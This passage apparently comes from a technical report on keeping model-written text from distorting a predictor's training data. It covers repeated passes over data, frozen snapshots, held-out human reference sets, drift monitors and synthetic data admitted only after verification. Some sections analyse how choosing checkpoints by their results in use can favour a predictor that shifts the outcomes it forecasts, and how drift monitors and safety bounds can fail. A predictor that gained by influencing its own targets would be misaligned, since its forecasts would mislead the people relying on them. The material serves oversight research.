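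Too many passes make a model worse, because it starts to memorise its training text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the usual formula for loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computing, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7, while a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes reached a worse 20.4.

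How much a model memorises depends partly on how it is trained. Lovelace and colleagues reduced the penalty by about 70 per cent with strong weight decay, which keeps pulling a network's parameters towards zero during training. The order of the text matters too. Chai and Xiong found that the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher when they repeated each part of the corpus several times before moving on than when they went through the whole corpus each time.

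Extra passes over a text, like resampled documents, add no evidence. In the earlier coin example, the posterior mean is 0.667, but a network trained repeatedly on the same ten flips with ordinary log loss settles at 0.7. If all ten flips had been heads, the network would settle at 1, while the posterior mean would be 0.917. Repetition therefore moves an ordinary model towards the exact frequencies in its data and away from the posterior. An objective whose only minimiser is Pₙ would avoid this. Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor gets closer to Pₙ through more computing, not more data.

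### How performance declines on later material

Li and colleagues trained a series of 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on crawls up to different cut-off dates, spaced about two years apart from 2013 to 2024. They compared each model's perplexity with that of the final model, which has a July 2024 cut-off. The figures for material after a model's cut-off are averages over all later dates, some more than ten years after the cut-off.

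| Test material | Extra perplexity on material from the model's own period | Extra perplexity on later material |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| News sites | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Wikipedia pages in the crawl | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Stack Overflow answers | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Manuals for PyTorch, a software library released in 2016 | 5.9% | 21.7% |
| Manuals for NumPy, a much older library | 0.8% | 1.5% |
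| Mathematics questions and answers | −2.8% | −2.2% |

How much old data hurts performance depends heavily on the subject. In mathematics, the older models did slightly better than the newest one, probably because the earlier crawls contained more relevant text.

The decline can also be fast. *TimeLMs* (2022) found that a model trained on Twitter posts up to early 2020 did 2.3 per cent worse on posts from the following quarter and 13.7 per cent worse on posts from the end of 2021.

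Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web corpora and tested it on all the other years. Loss rose steadily with the gap between training and test years. Generalizing to later years was harder than generalizing to earlier ones, which is a disadvantage for models trained on a frozen snapshot because they are always used after the snapshot was taken.

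Some of this decline has causes other than missing knowledge. Thomas and colleagues found that the length, vocabulary and topics of web text had been shifting since 2013, and that topics changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. On pages from after 2022, a model trained on older text also scores worse because it assigns lower probability to chatbot prose. That part of the decline isn't a drawback for a developer who wants a clean target.

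Letting a model look up current documents does not fully make up for old training data. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models' accuracy fell on questions from 2020 to 2024, fell faster after their training data ended, and still fell when they could retrieve documents. Retrieval could also expose a clean predictor to its own outputs, because the retrieved pages become part of the question x in Pₙ(y | x) even though the dataset stays frozen. If five of those pages repeat last month's forecast, the predictor needs the same labels to discount them as it would if they were in the training data.

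### Models trained only on historical text

Historical models show the effect of a much older cut-off. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens and built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, using web text from FineWeb. The two did similarly well on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic. On knowledge tests, talkie did clearly worse, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

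Poor scanning explains some of the rest. In a controlled test, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, counting an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and added accurate information. The chat version of talkie answered correctly for 34.5 per cent of events before its cut-off and for none after it. For the better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions, the figures were 6.2 per cent before the cut-off and 0.1 per cent after it. As intended, these models could rarely answer correctly about later events, but the smaller ones also did poorly on earlier events.

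The style of the questions also affects the scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Anyone testing a 2022 snapshot on material from 2026 could, to a lesser degree, mistake the effect of unfamiliar wording for a lack of knowledge.

### An honest posterior on old data

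A posterior given data up to 2022 is as well defined as one given data up to yesterday, and just as honest, since no answer depends on the effects of giving it. Old data make a predictor uncertain about recent events, and an accurate posterior includes that uncertainty.

For example, suppose an event occurs in 30 per cent of 10,000 records from 2022, and its rate typically moves by 2 percentage points a year in either direction. Sampling error is only about 0.5 points, but four years of drift add a typical error of 4 points, so the posterior for 2026 should have a standard deviation of about 4.0 points. Having a million records from 2022 would hardly change this, but adding 500 from 2026 would reduce it to 1.8 points.

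This works only if the theories in the prior allow for drift. A reasoner who assumes that the rate never changes would report a standard deviation of 0.5 points in 2026 and be about nine times too confident. More generally, a snapshot supports sound forecasts as long as the mechanisms behind the old data still operate. The laws of physics will still hold, but the way students write essays changed after 2022, and collecting more essays from before then would not show how.

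Some of the lost information matters for safety, because the scaffold in the Scientist AI design withholds answers based on the predictor's estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues' theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, and they leave open whether the data are sufficient to reveal the relevant hazards. A predictor trained on data up to 2022 might judge advice about a computer system harmless because its data don't include an attack discovered in 2025.

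The snapshot would also contain no examples of people reacting to the predictor, so the predictor would have to estimate the effects of its own forecasts from how people respond to human experts, weather services and opinion polls.

### Adding dated measurements

One compromise is to freeze the text but keep adding measurements, official records and sensor readings. Measurements carry much less of a model's influence than prose does. A price index can't contain a chatbot's opinions or phrasing, though it may reflect purchases that a model's forecast caused.

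Adding them does reopen the route through record n + 1. How much influence gets in depends on the kind of record:

| New record | Can a published forecast change the value? | Can it change which values enter the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake readings from fixed stations | No | No |
| Temperatures at existing weather stations | Hardly | Only if someone moves or closes stations |
| Food prices | Yes | Rarely, if statisticians choose the goods in advance |
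| Police records of crime | Yes | Yes, because police find more crime where they patrol more |
| Court judgments and official reports | Yes | Yes, and a chatbot may have written some of the text |

When a forecast changes a value, such as the price of rice, the measurement of that value is still true. A dated record of the forecast lets the predictor consider the forecast as a cause of the change.

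A forecast is more likely to mislead when it changes what people measure. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, and the police normally record 40 per cent of them. A predictor wrongly rates the first district as more dangerous, so the police send extra patrols and record 60 per cent of the burglaries there. Every entry in the next dataset is accurate, but the totals of 60 and 40 appear to confirm the forecast. If the dataset also includes the number of patrols in each district, the predictor can learn how patrols affect the count and correct for them.

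## Held-out human reference sets

A reference set is a sample of text known to be human-written, which developers keep out of training and use only for measurement. Unlike tracking, filtering and freezing, it doesn't change what a predictor learns from. Developers can use it to check whether each new version of a predictor has moved away from human writing, and how often a filter wrongly removes human text.

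### Building and scoring a set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect writing of the kinds the predictor should match, with extra material on rare subjects.
2. Certify that people wrote it, and record how anyone knows.
3. Seal the set by publishing its hash, keeping the text off the web and searching every training corpus for copied passages.
4. Score each generation of the predictor on the set, using log loss, calibration and coverage of rare content.
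5. Generate text from the predictor and compare it with the human text.

If human text follows a distribution P and the predictor has learned Q, the expected log loss is

H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. KL(P‖Q) is the extra loss from the predictor's errors. Nobody knows H(P) for human writing, so developers can't tell from a single score how far the predictor is from P. But H(P) is the same for every generation scored on the same set, so it cancels when developers subtract one generation's loss from another's.

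Log loss on human text can miss serious faults in what a predictor writes. Suppose one in ten of its documents is nonsense and the rest follow the distribution of human writing exactly. It then gives any human document at least 90 per cent of the correct probability, which adds at most 0.105 nats to the document's total loss. For a 500-token document, that is about 0.0002 nats per token.

Comparing generated text with human text would reveal the nonsense. A two-sample test pools the two groups, shuffles the labels many times and counts how often a random split gives a difference as large as the real one. MAUVE, introduced in 2021, sorts texts into clusters by their embeddings and compares how often each group falls into each cluster. Its score runs from near 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. With enough text, any imperfect predictor fails a two-sample test, so how much the difference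 changes from one model generation to the next is more informative than whether the model passes.

### How many documents a drift test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same items. Log loss involves no random sampling of answers, so the formula reduces to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' losses on a document. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the test's power).

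Suppose developers want to detect a change of 0.01 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 1 per cent. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.) If s is 0.5, they need about 19,600 documents (7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0001). Detecting a change of 0.001 nats would take nearly two million.

The comparison has to be paired, with both models scoring the same documents. Some documents are hard for every model, and subtracting the losses document by document removes that shared variation. If each model's losses had a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them were 0.875, the standard deviation of the differences, s, would be 0.5. With separate samples, each model would need about 157,000 documents.

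The formula also assumes that documents are independent, but texts by one author or about one event tend to be easy or hard together. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of dependence tripled the standard error. An increase that large would require nine times as many documents, so it is better to recruit more authors than to ask each one for more text.

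Calibration can be a more sensitive test than log loss. In the earlier reduced-temperature loop with λ = 0.1, the model settled near 0.716 when the true rate was 0.7. That error adds only 0.0006 nats to the log loss, so detecting it that way would take about 25,000 events. A calibration check, which compares the average forecast with the observed frequency, would take about 6,400 events.

Rare content needs its own sample. A subject that appears in one document in 1,000 would appear in only about 20 of the 19,600, too few for a reliable score. Developers can collect extra documents on many rare subjects and score them as a group.

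### Checking the test itself

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies the checks that laboratories use on their scales to a related problem, detecting changes in a model's behaviour after further training. Kaplan first compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then tested models trained on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful, to find the smallest change the test could detect. When the test finds nothing, the method gives an upper limit on the size of any change it could have missed.

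Developers could do the same for drift towards model-written text by training small models on data with known shares of synthetic text. For the no-difference check, they should compare two training runs that use the same data but different random starting values. The sample-size formula accounts for the choice of documents but not for this variation between runs.

In a preliminary run by Kaplan, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not show shifts that were clear in two of them, which is a reason to score each genre in a reference set separately. Kaplan also found that a model that reasoned before answering barely changed its answers until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The Scientist AI predictor can also answer directly or by averaging over explanations it generates,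 so a drift test should cover both methods.

General progress can also hide drift. OpenAI has scored 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using this kind of score to compare models between developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If loss on human prose fell at the later rate, about three weeks of progress would offset a drift of 0.01. A fairer comparison is with a control model that has the same design and computing budget but trains on older, cleaner data, though this is expensive at full scale.

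### Certifying human origin after 2022

A reliable date is usually enough to show that a person wrote a text from before 2023. For newer text, collectors can supervise people as they write, record their drafting, or commission authors whose identity and earlier work they know. Each of these methods changes the sample. For example, few people would write a love letter or a forum rant in a supervised room.

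Early studies suggested that many online workers were using language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used them for a summarising task. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports that language models used as detectors flagged about 31 per cent of responses in post-2022 surveys.

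The most direct current evidence gives a much lower figure for Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 of their submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time, although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once. Five per cent of the workers made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions, and excluding those workers lowers the rate to 0.4 per cent.

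That count leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. It also covers every kind of study, including multiple-choice surveys, so the rate for long writing tasks could be higher. Collectors can't rely on the platform's approval process either. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed both a ban on AI and a payment decision for 60 assisted submissions, and the worker was paid for every one.

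The choice of platform makes a large difference to how much AI use is detected. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in summer 2025 and recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They detected no AI use among another 50 Prolific workers asked to avoid it.

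Recording can't catch someone who retypes a chatbot's answer, though Xu and Malkin point out that retyping would save little time in a survey. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked poorly. At least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

A few per cent of model-written text in a reference set can hide the drift the set is meant to detect. Suppose a new predictor's loss rises by 0.01 on human text but falls by 0.1 on model-written text. If the set is 1 per cent model-written, the measured rise is 0.0089. At 8 per cent it is 0.0012, and at 10 per cent the loss appears to fall.

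Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour. If each document takes half an hour to write, 19,600 documents would cost $147,000 at that rate, before platform fees, supervision and checking. Detecting a change half as large would cost about $590,000.

Developers can use some of the same text to measure a filter's false-alarm rate, because any flag on human text is a false alarm. Estimating a 2 per cent rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 documents in each genre. Myakala and colleagues' filter needed separate text for setting its threshold. They set the threshold on samples the same size as the batches the filter would check, because small batches vary more and would otherwise trigger too many alarms.

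### Drift, real change and reuse

A reference set from before 2023 is nearly free of chatbot influence, but a 2026 predictor may do worse on it simply because the world and the language have changed. A newly written set avoids this problem, but the people writing it have spent years reading chatbot text.

Scoring both sets against a control model helps separate the causes. Real change should make a model trained on newer data worse on the old set and better on the fresh one. If it does worse on both, drift towards model-written text is more likely. However, the predictor's loss on the fresh set will also fall if people have begun to write like it, and the scores can't distinguish this from the predictor having learned about real events.

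Reusing a reference set gradually makes it less reliable, even if no model trains on it. Suppose developers try ten equally good designs on the 19,600 documents and keep the one with the lowest loss. By luck alone, the winner will look about 0.004 nats better than it is, which is a large part of the 0.01 nats they hoped to detect. Using new documents for each generation prevents this. Alternatively, someone outside the training team can hold the set and report only whether drift has passed an agreed limit.

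### Good imitation and true beliefs

A low loss on human text shows that a predictor imitates people well. If 60 per cent of writers repeat a popular misconception, the predictor that scores best gives it a 60 per cent chance of appearing in the next text. The loss doesn't measure the probability the predictor assigns to the misconception being true.

Bengio and colleagues separate these two questions by using records that attribute each statement to its source. They suggest testing predictors with pairs such as "this source said X" and "X", and checking that the answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. Developers need a second reference set, containing measurements, computed results and proven statements, to test whether the predictor's answers about X itself are accurate.

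The training objective J measures the predictor's distance from the posterior Pₙ, so it can also help locate a problem. If J is close to zero but the loss on human text has risen compared with a control, the predictor has reached Pₙ, and the data have shifted Pₙ itself. If J is still high, the cause may be incomplete training.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its results in use

During training, developers save many versions of a predictor, called checkpoints, and usually keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. This is harmless if they finalized the data before releasing any checkpoints. If they gather the data afterwards, a checkpoint can get the lowest error by changing the outcomes it predicts.

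Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance, and developers release two checkpoints in different cities. Checkpoint A forecasts 90 per cent, and people act on the forecast, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Checkpoint B forecasts 50 per cent, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

| Version | Average log loss on events from before release | Average log loss on events from after release |
|---|---|---|
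| A, forecasting 90% | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| B, forecasting 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Data from before the release correctly favour B, but later data favour A because of A's effect on the world. Text certified as human-written can have the same fault. If people in A's city pick up its phrases, A will predict their writing better, even though they wrote every word themselves.

Bengio and colleagues therefore allow checkpoint selection to depend only on metrics from the fixed dataset Dₙ. Developers may use text that an earlier version influenced to choose among unreleased candidates, once that text is part of the new run's closed dataset. A candidate doesn't gain from its own effects, but it may still gain from the earlier version's influence if it resembles that version.

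Their safety theorem shows why selection matters. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to

C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training favours predictors for their effects. Picking the best of five checkpoints by their results in use can multiply the chance of getting any particular kind of predictor by up to five. If each of ten releases repeats this choice, starting from the checkpoint picked for the previous one, the limit grows to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

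That is a worst case, and real selection would be much weaker. But small trials may not reveal the problem. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, selecting among programs increased the shift in users only once the programs were more than about 60 per cent accurate. Below that, the selected programs changed their users less than ordinary training did.

### Responding when a monitor shows drift

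Passive monitoring means scoring a released predictor on new human text without using the score to choose between versions. Any response to a bad score affects which predictors stay in use, but the effect can be small. If 95 per cent of training runs would pass the test, keeping only those that pass can raise the chance of getting any particular kind of predictor by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If only one run in twenty passes and developers retrain until one does, the limit is 20.

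| Response to an alarm on text from after release | Does it select a predictor for its effects? |
|---|---|
| Pause or withdraw the release | Hardly, if alarms are rare |
| Look for the cause in the logs, labels and filters | No |
| Correct the dataset, close it and train again | Not within the new run, though the data may still carry earlier influence |
| Switch to the released checkpoint that scored best on that text | Yes |
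| Retrain and release again until a version passes | Yes |

Developers should set the alarm's threshold and their response to it in advance, so that they aren't tempted to keep adjusting the predictor until its score improves. They can also repair the data by adding more human text. Once they have finished testing with a reference set, they can unseal it and train on it, but they then need a new set for the next test. In simple models, even one outside observation per generation was enough to prevent collapse.

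## Synthetic data admitted only after verification

Provenance tracking, filters and snapshots all aim to keep generated text out of training. The fifth safeguard lets generated data in, provided a verifier has checked it. A verifier is a procedure outside the generator that accepts or rejects generated items, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. The pipeline has four steps:

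1. The model generates an item, for example the claim that 91 is prime.
2. The verifier checks it. Here a short program tries small divisors and finds that 7 × 13 = 91.
3. Developers label the item with the verdict, the verifier's name and version, and the model that proposed it.
4. The next model trains on the labelled item.

The model was wrong about 91, but the dataset record is correct because the label came from arithmetic. The model's output affected only which number was checked. Verification can therefore make the answers in a dataset independent of the generator, but the generator still determines which questions are included.

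### Verifiers from most to least independent

| Verifier | How the generator could influence the verdict | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | By exploiting a bug in the checker, or by stating the wrong theorem | The formal statement follows from the axioms |
| Program execution | By writing the tests, or fitting the program to them | The program gave these outputs for these inputs |
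| Physical experiment | By choosing which experiment to run | The instrument gave this reading |
| Person | Through persuasive wording, or opinions the person picked up from chatbots | This person accepted the item |
| Another model | Through similar training data and habits | That model accepted the item |
| The model itself | Directly, since the same parameters produce the answer and the verdict | The model agrees with itself |

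In the Scientist AI design, records from proof checkers, program runs and experiments count as facts. A verdict from a person or a model enters the dataset only as a claim attributed to its source.

Most machine-checked mathematics now uses Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their talk *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks every step in the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. But the kernel can have faults. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a past soundness bug, an error that could let a checker accept a false theorem. People can guard against this by exporting the proof and checking it with independent software, an option Lean's chief architect describes in another talk called *Lean* (de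 Moura, 2026).

A larger risk is that the formal theorem differs from the claim people attach to it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with such code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from partway through the paper. A developer who stored that paper's abstract with the label "checked in Lean" would be marking as proven a statement that Lean had not checked. Storing the formal statement instead avoids this mistake.

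The same care applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. OpenAI constructed a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of this one counterexample, while the accompanying papers state that infinitely many such spaces exist. The counterexample can enter a dataset as a machine-checked fact, but the broader result would first need its own formal proof.

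Running a program on 40 tests also shows only whether it passes those tests, while "this program is correct" is a claim about every possible input. A proof can establish that claim. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed its test suite, and then proved the code correct for every input.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They calculated each verifier's gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The gain was largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models.

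### Why rejected items matter

Suppose a model generates 1,000 statements, 300 of them true, and a perfect verifier checks them all. If developers train only on the 300 accepted statements, the next model learns that statements of this kind are always true. If they train on all 1,000 with the verdicts attached, it learns that 30 per cent of this set is true.

Suppose the verifier accepts 95 per cent of true statements and 5 per cent of false ones. It then accepts 285 true statements and 35 false ones, so 11 per cent of the accepted statements are false, and it rejects 15 true statements. A developer who knows the error rates and keeps all the verdicts can still recover the share of statements that are true with the correction used earlier for detectors, (0.32 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.30. The correction requires the total number of statements checked, so a developer who kept only the accepted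 statements can't use it.

The same verifier does much worse on harder material. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements are true, it accepts about 59, and 84 per cent of those are false. A developer who tested the verifier only on easy statements would greatly overestimate its reliability on hard ones.

Proof checkers create a further difficulty because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that the theorem is false. Suppose a search proves 250 of 300 true statements, refutes 500 of 700 false ones, and leaves the other 250 unsettled. Only 20 per cent of the unsettled statements are true, so dropping them would remove the hardest cases and raise the share of true statements from 30 to 33 per cent. Developers can instead record "a search of one hour found neither a proof nor a refutation", which is a true statement about the computation.

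Bengio and colleagues' formal model can already represent this information. Every record is a statement that someone has observed to be true, so a refuted statement would enter as its negation. Each record also has a selection variable, which identifies the statement that was chosen for observation. The posterior is conditioned on both the choice and the truth of the statement, so an ideal reasoner who knows that only true statements can enter the dataset wouldn't conclude that every proposed statement is true. Nothing prevents an ordinary network trained on a list of accepted statements from making that mistake.

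### How good a verifier has to be

An imperfect verifier can be good enough for some purposes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied models that learn from generated labels. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the probability that the verifier keeps a correct label, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1−p)φ > pψ, which rearranges to

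p < p*, where p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

They proved that p* is a sharp threshold. Below it, the trained model agrees with the best possible classifier on every case, and above it, the model agrees on none. The proof assumes two equally common classes, a linear classifier, unlimited data, and a verifier that judges each item independently. The version given here also assumes that the verifier treats both classes alike.

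With no verifier, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 50 per cent. The verifier in the example has a p* of 95 per cent, so it could make a dataset usable even if nearly 19 out of 20 labels were wrong.

This guarantee is too weak for a posterior-matching target, because accuracy here depends only on which answer the classifier ranks first. If 70 per cent of the labels are wrong, the 95 per cent verifier leaves a set in which 89 per cent are right. A model that learned this set exactly would always rank the right answer first, but it would give that answer a probability of 0.89 even where the truth is certain. More data filtered in the same way wouldn't correct that probability.

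The pattern of errors also matters. If a generator is nearly always wrong about one kind of case, wrong labels can outnumber right ones there even when p is well below the threshold overall. In one of Feng and colleagues' finite-data simulations with a weak verifier, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples surprisingly did better than models trained on more.

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task with exact answers that standard software can calculate. They then had the network label 12 million new matrices and kept the roughly 20 per cent of answers that were within 1 per cent of the truth. A new network trained on these answers was accurate to within 2 per cent on 95 per cent of test cases, compared with 67 per cent for the original. Training on unverified answers produced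 a network worse than the original, even with 10 million examples.

They also trained the language model Llama 2 on an eighth of a large dataset of news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise every article in the dataset. The verifier compared its summaries with the professional ones and kept the closest eighth. A model trained on those beat one trained on all the professional summaries. This kind of verifier can be used only where people have already written the answers.

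Of the other two verifiers in this experiment, Llama 3 selected summaries no better than chance, even though it wrote better ones than Llama 2. But Llama 2 improved when it selected its own summaries by the probability it assigned them. Feng and colleagues explain that it was choosing among articles as well as summaries, from a larger pool than it had trained on, and tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from.

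### When the choice of questions matters

As with detectors, a filter changes P(y | x) if it selects by the answer y, but not if it selects only by the question x. Training only on accepted statements selects by the answer, so it changes P(y | x).

How a model's self-generated problems affect a predictor of its success depends on what is recorded about each problem. Suppose the model's programs pass their tests 90 per cent of the time on short problems and 40 per cent on long ones. Users ask for both equally often, so the pass rate on their requests is 65 per cent. When the model generates its own practice problems, 80 per cent of them are short, so its pass rate rises to 80 per cent. A predictor trained on the practice results still learns the rates of 90 and 40 per cent if the records include each problem's length. If they contain only the label "programming problem", it learns 80 per cent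 and will be overconfident about users' requests.

Letting a model choose the questions does not distort conditional probabilities if each recorded question includes everything that influenced both the choice and the answer. Errors arise when the model used a clue that the record omits. For example, a model might propose only medical hypotheses hinted at in unpublished notes it had seen. If the dataset omits the notes, untested hypotheses of the same kind will look more promising than they are.

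Even with complete records, a real network has to generalise from the questions it was trained on. It may learn a lot about short problems and very little about long ones. An exact posterior would at least be uncertain about the long ones, but a network trained on very few of them may not be.

A verifier can unintentionally change the mix of questions. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a verifier that has the exact answers and accepts any generated answer within a set distance of them. A stricter limit makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them, and the remaining questions tend to be ones the generator already handled well. When developers retrained only part of the model, tightening the limit first reduced the error and then increased it.

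Sheen and Zhou also found that some randomness in the generator helps. The verifier can only select from the answers the generator gives. Suppose the right answer is 10, the generator's answers average 8, and the verifier accepts anything from 9 to 11. If the answers hardly vary, the verifier accepts none. If they have a standard deviation of 2, it accepts 24 per cent, and the accepted answers average 9.84.

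Developers can reduce the generator's influence over the questions by taking them from other sources, such as lists of open problems, users' requests or random sampling. They can also set quotas for each kind of question, though these help only with the kinds someone has thought to list.

### Repeated rounds and the verifier's own errors

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own verified outputs. In their analysis, the verifier has a "knowledge center", its own estimate of the quantity the model is learning. It accepts generated data close enough to this estimate and rejects the rest, without revealing the estimate.

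Suppose the true average of a measurement is 10, readings have a standard deviation of 2, and a model trained on a few real readings estimates the average at 8. The verifier estimates it at 10.5 and accepts generated readings between 7.5 and 13.5. In each round, the model generates unlimited readings around its current estimate, with the same standard deviation, and the mean of the accepted readings becomes its new estimate.

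| Round | Model's average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 9.27 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 9.84 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 10.14 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 10.30 | +0.30 |
| 5 | 10.39 | +0.39 |
| Eventually | 10.50 | +0.50 |

The first three rounds reduce the error from 2 to 0.14. After that, the model moves away from the truth and towards the verifier's estimate. A developer who stopped testing after three rounds would think the method worked.

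Yi and colleagues prove both parts of this pattern for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight-line relationship. In the first round, filtering reduces the random error that comes from the model's small real dataset, but adds some of the verifier's bias. The model improves if the bias is small and there are enough accepted samples. Over many rounds, provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, and in the limit the original real data have no influence. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but on the same estimate.

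If the verifier's estimate is exactly right, the model gradually converges on the truth. In the example, a verifier centred on 10 that accepts readings from 7 to 13 moves the average from 8 to only 8.98 in the first round, however many readings the model generates.

Yi and colleagues also tested an image generator trained on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. Their verifier was a classifier trained on all 60,000 pictures in the dataset and an equal number of generated ones. In each round, it kept the 10% of new pictures it rated most realistic, with a separate quota for each digit so that easily drawn digits would not be overrepresented. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.2 on a standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 pictures scored 17.6. Without a verifier, quality got much worse.

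The remaining gap is partly due to the verifier, which tended to reject styles of digit that were harder to generate. A second measure, based on the probability the model gives to real pictures, improved less and could start to get worse after about ten rounds. This measure is closer to log loss, so its results matter more for a predictor whose probabilities have to be right.

In a later test with a language model, Yi and colleagues retrained SmolLM2 on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. The verifier kept the one-eighth of summaries that best matched human-written ones, and quality rose consistently. They list the fixed verifier as a limitation, because developers often update their verifiers along with their models.

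For a posterior-matching target, the endpoint of such a loop depends on the verifier. If the verifier is a year-old version of the same model, the loop brings back that version's opinions, even after developers have removed all its text from the dataset. A human panel likewise brings in its own opinions, some of which may have come from a chatbot. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that selection also becomes biased when each verifier has seen only a small, unrepresentative part of the data, as can happen when hospitals can't pool their records.

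### What a model can learn by checking itself

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, study a model that has no outside verifier and filters its own outputs using internal confidence scores. They prove that error grows exponentially when a model is trained repeatedly without enough real data, but that this filtering can prevent collapse even when all the training data is synthetic.

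Preventing collapse means keeping what the first model knew, which is different from learning something new. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make the distinction exact. Let X be the facts to be learned, D the real data, S the signal from a verifier, and Z the trained model. The information that the model can hold about the facts is limited by

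I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. The last term is what the verifier adds beyond the real data. If the verifier is the model itself, S is a product of D and random numbers, and the last term is zero. This is the general form of the earlier result about generated coin flips, which left the correct belief about the coin unchanged.

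Suppose a predictor's only information about the 1,000 statements is that 30 per cent of them are true. A perfect verdict on a statement removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty about it, and a verdict from the 95 per cent verifier removes 0.62 bits. Repeating the predictor's own estimate of 30 per cent removes none.

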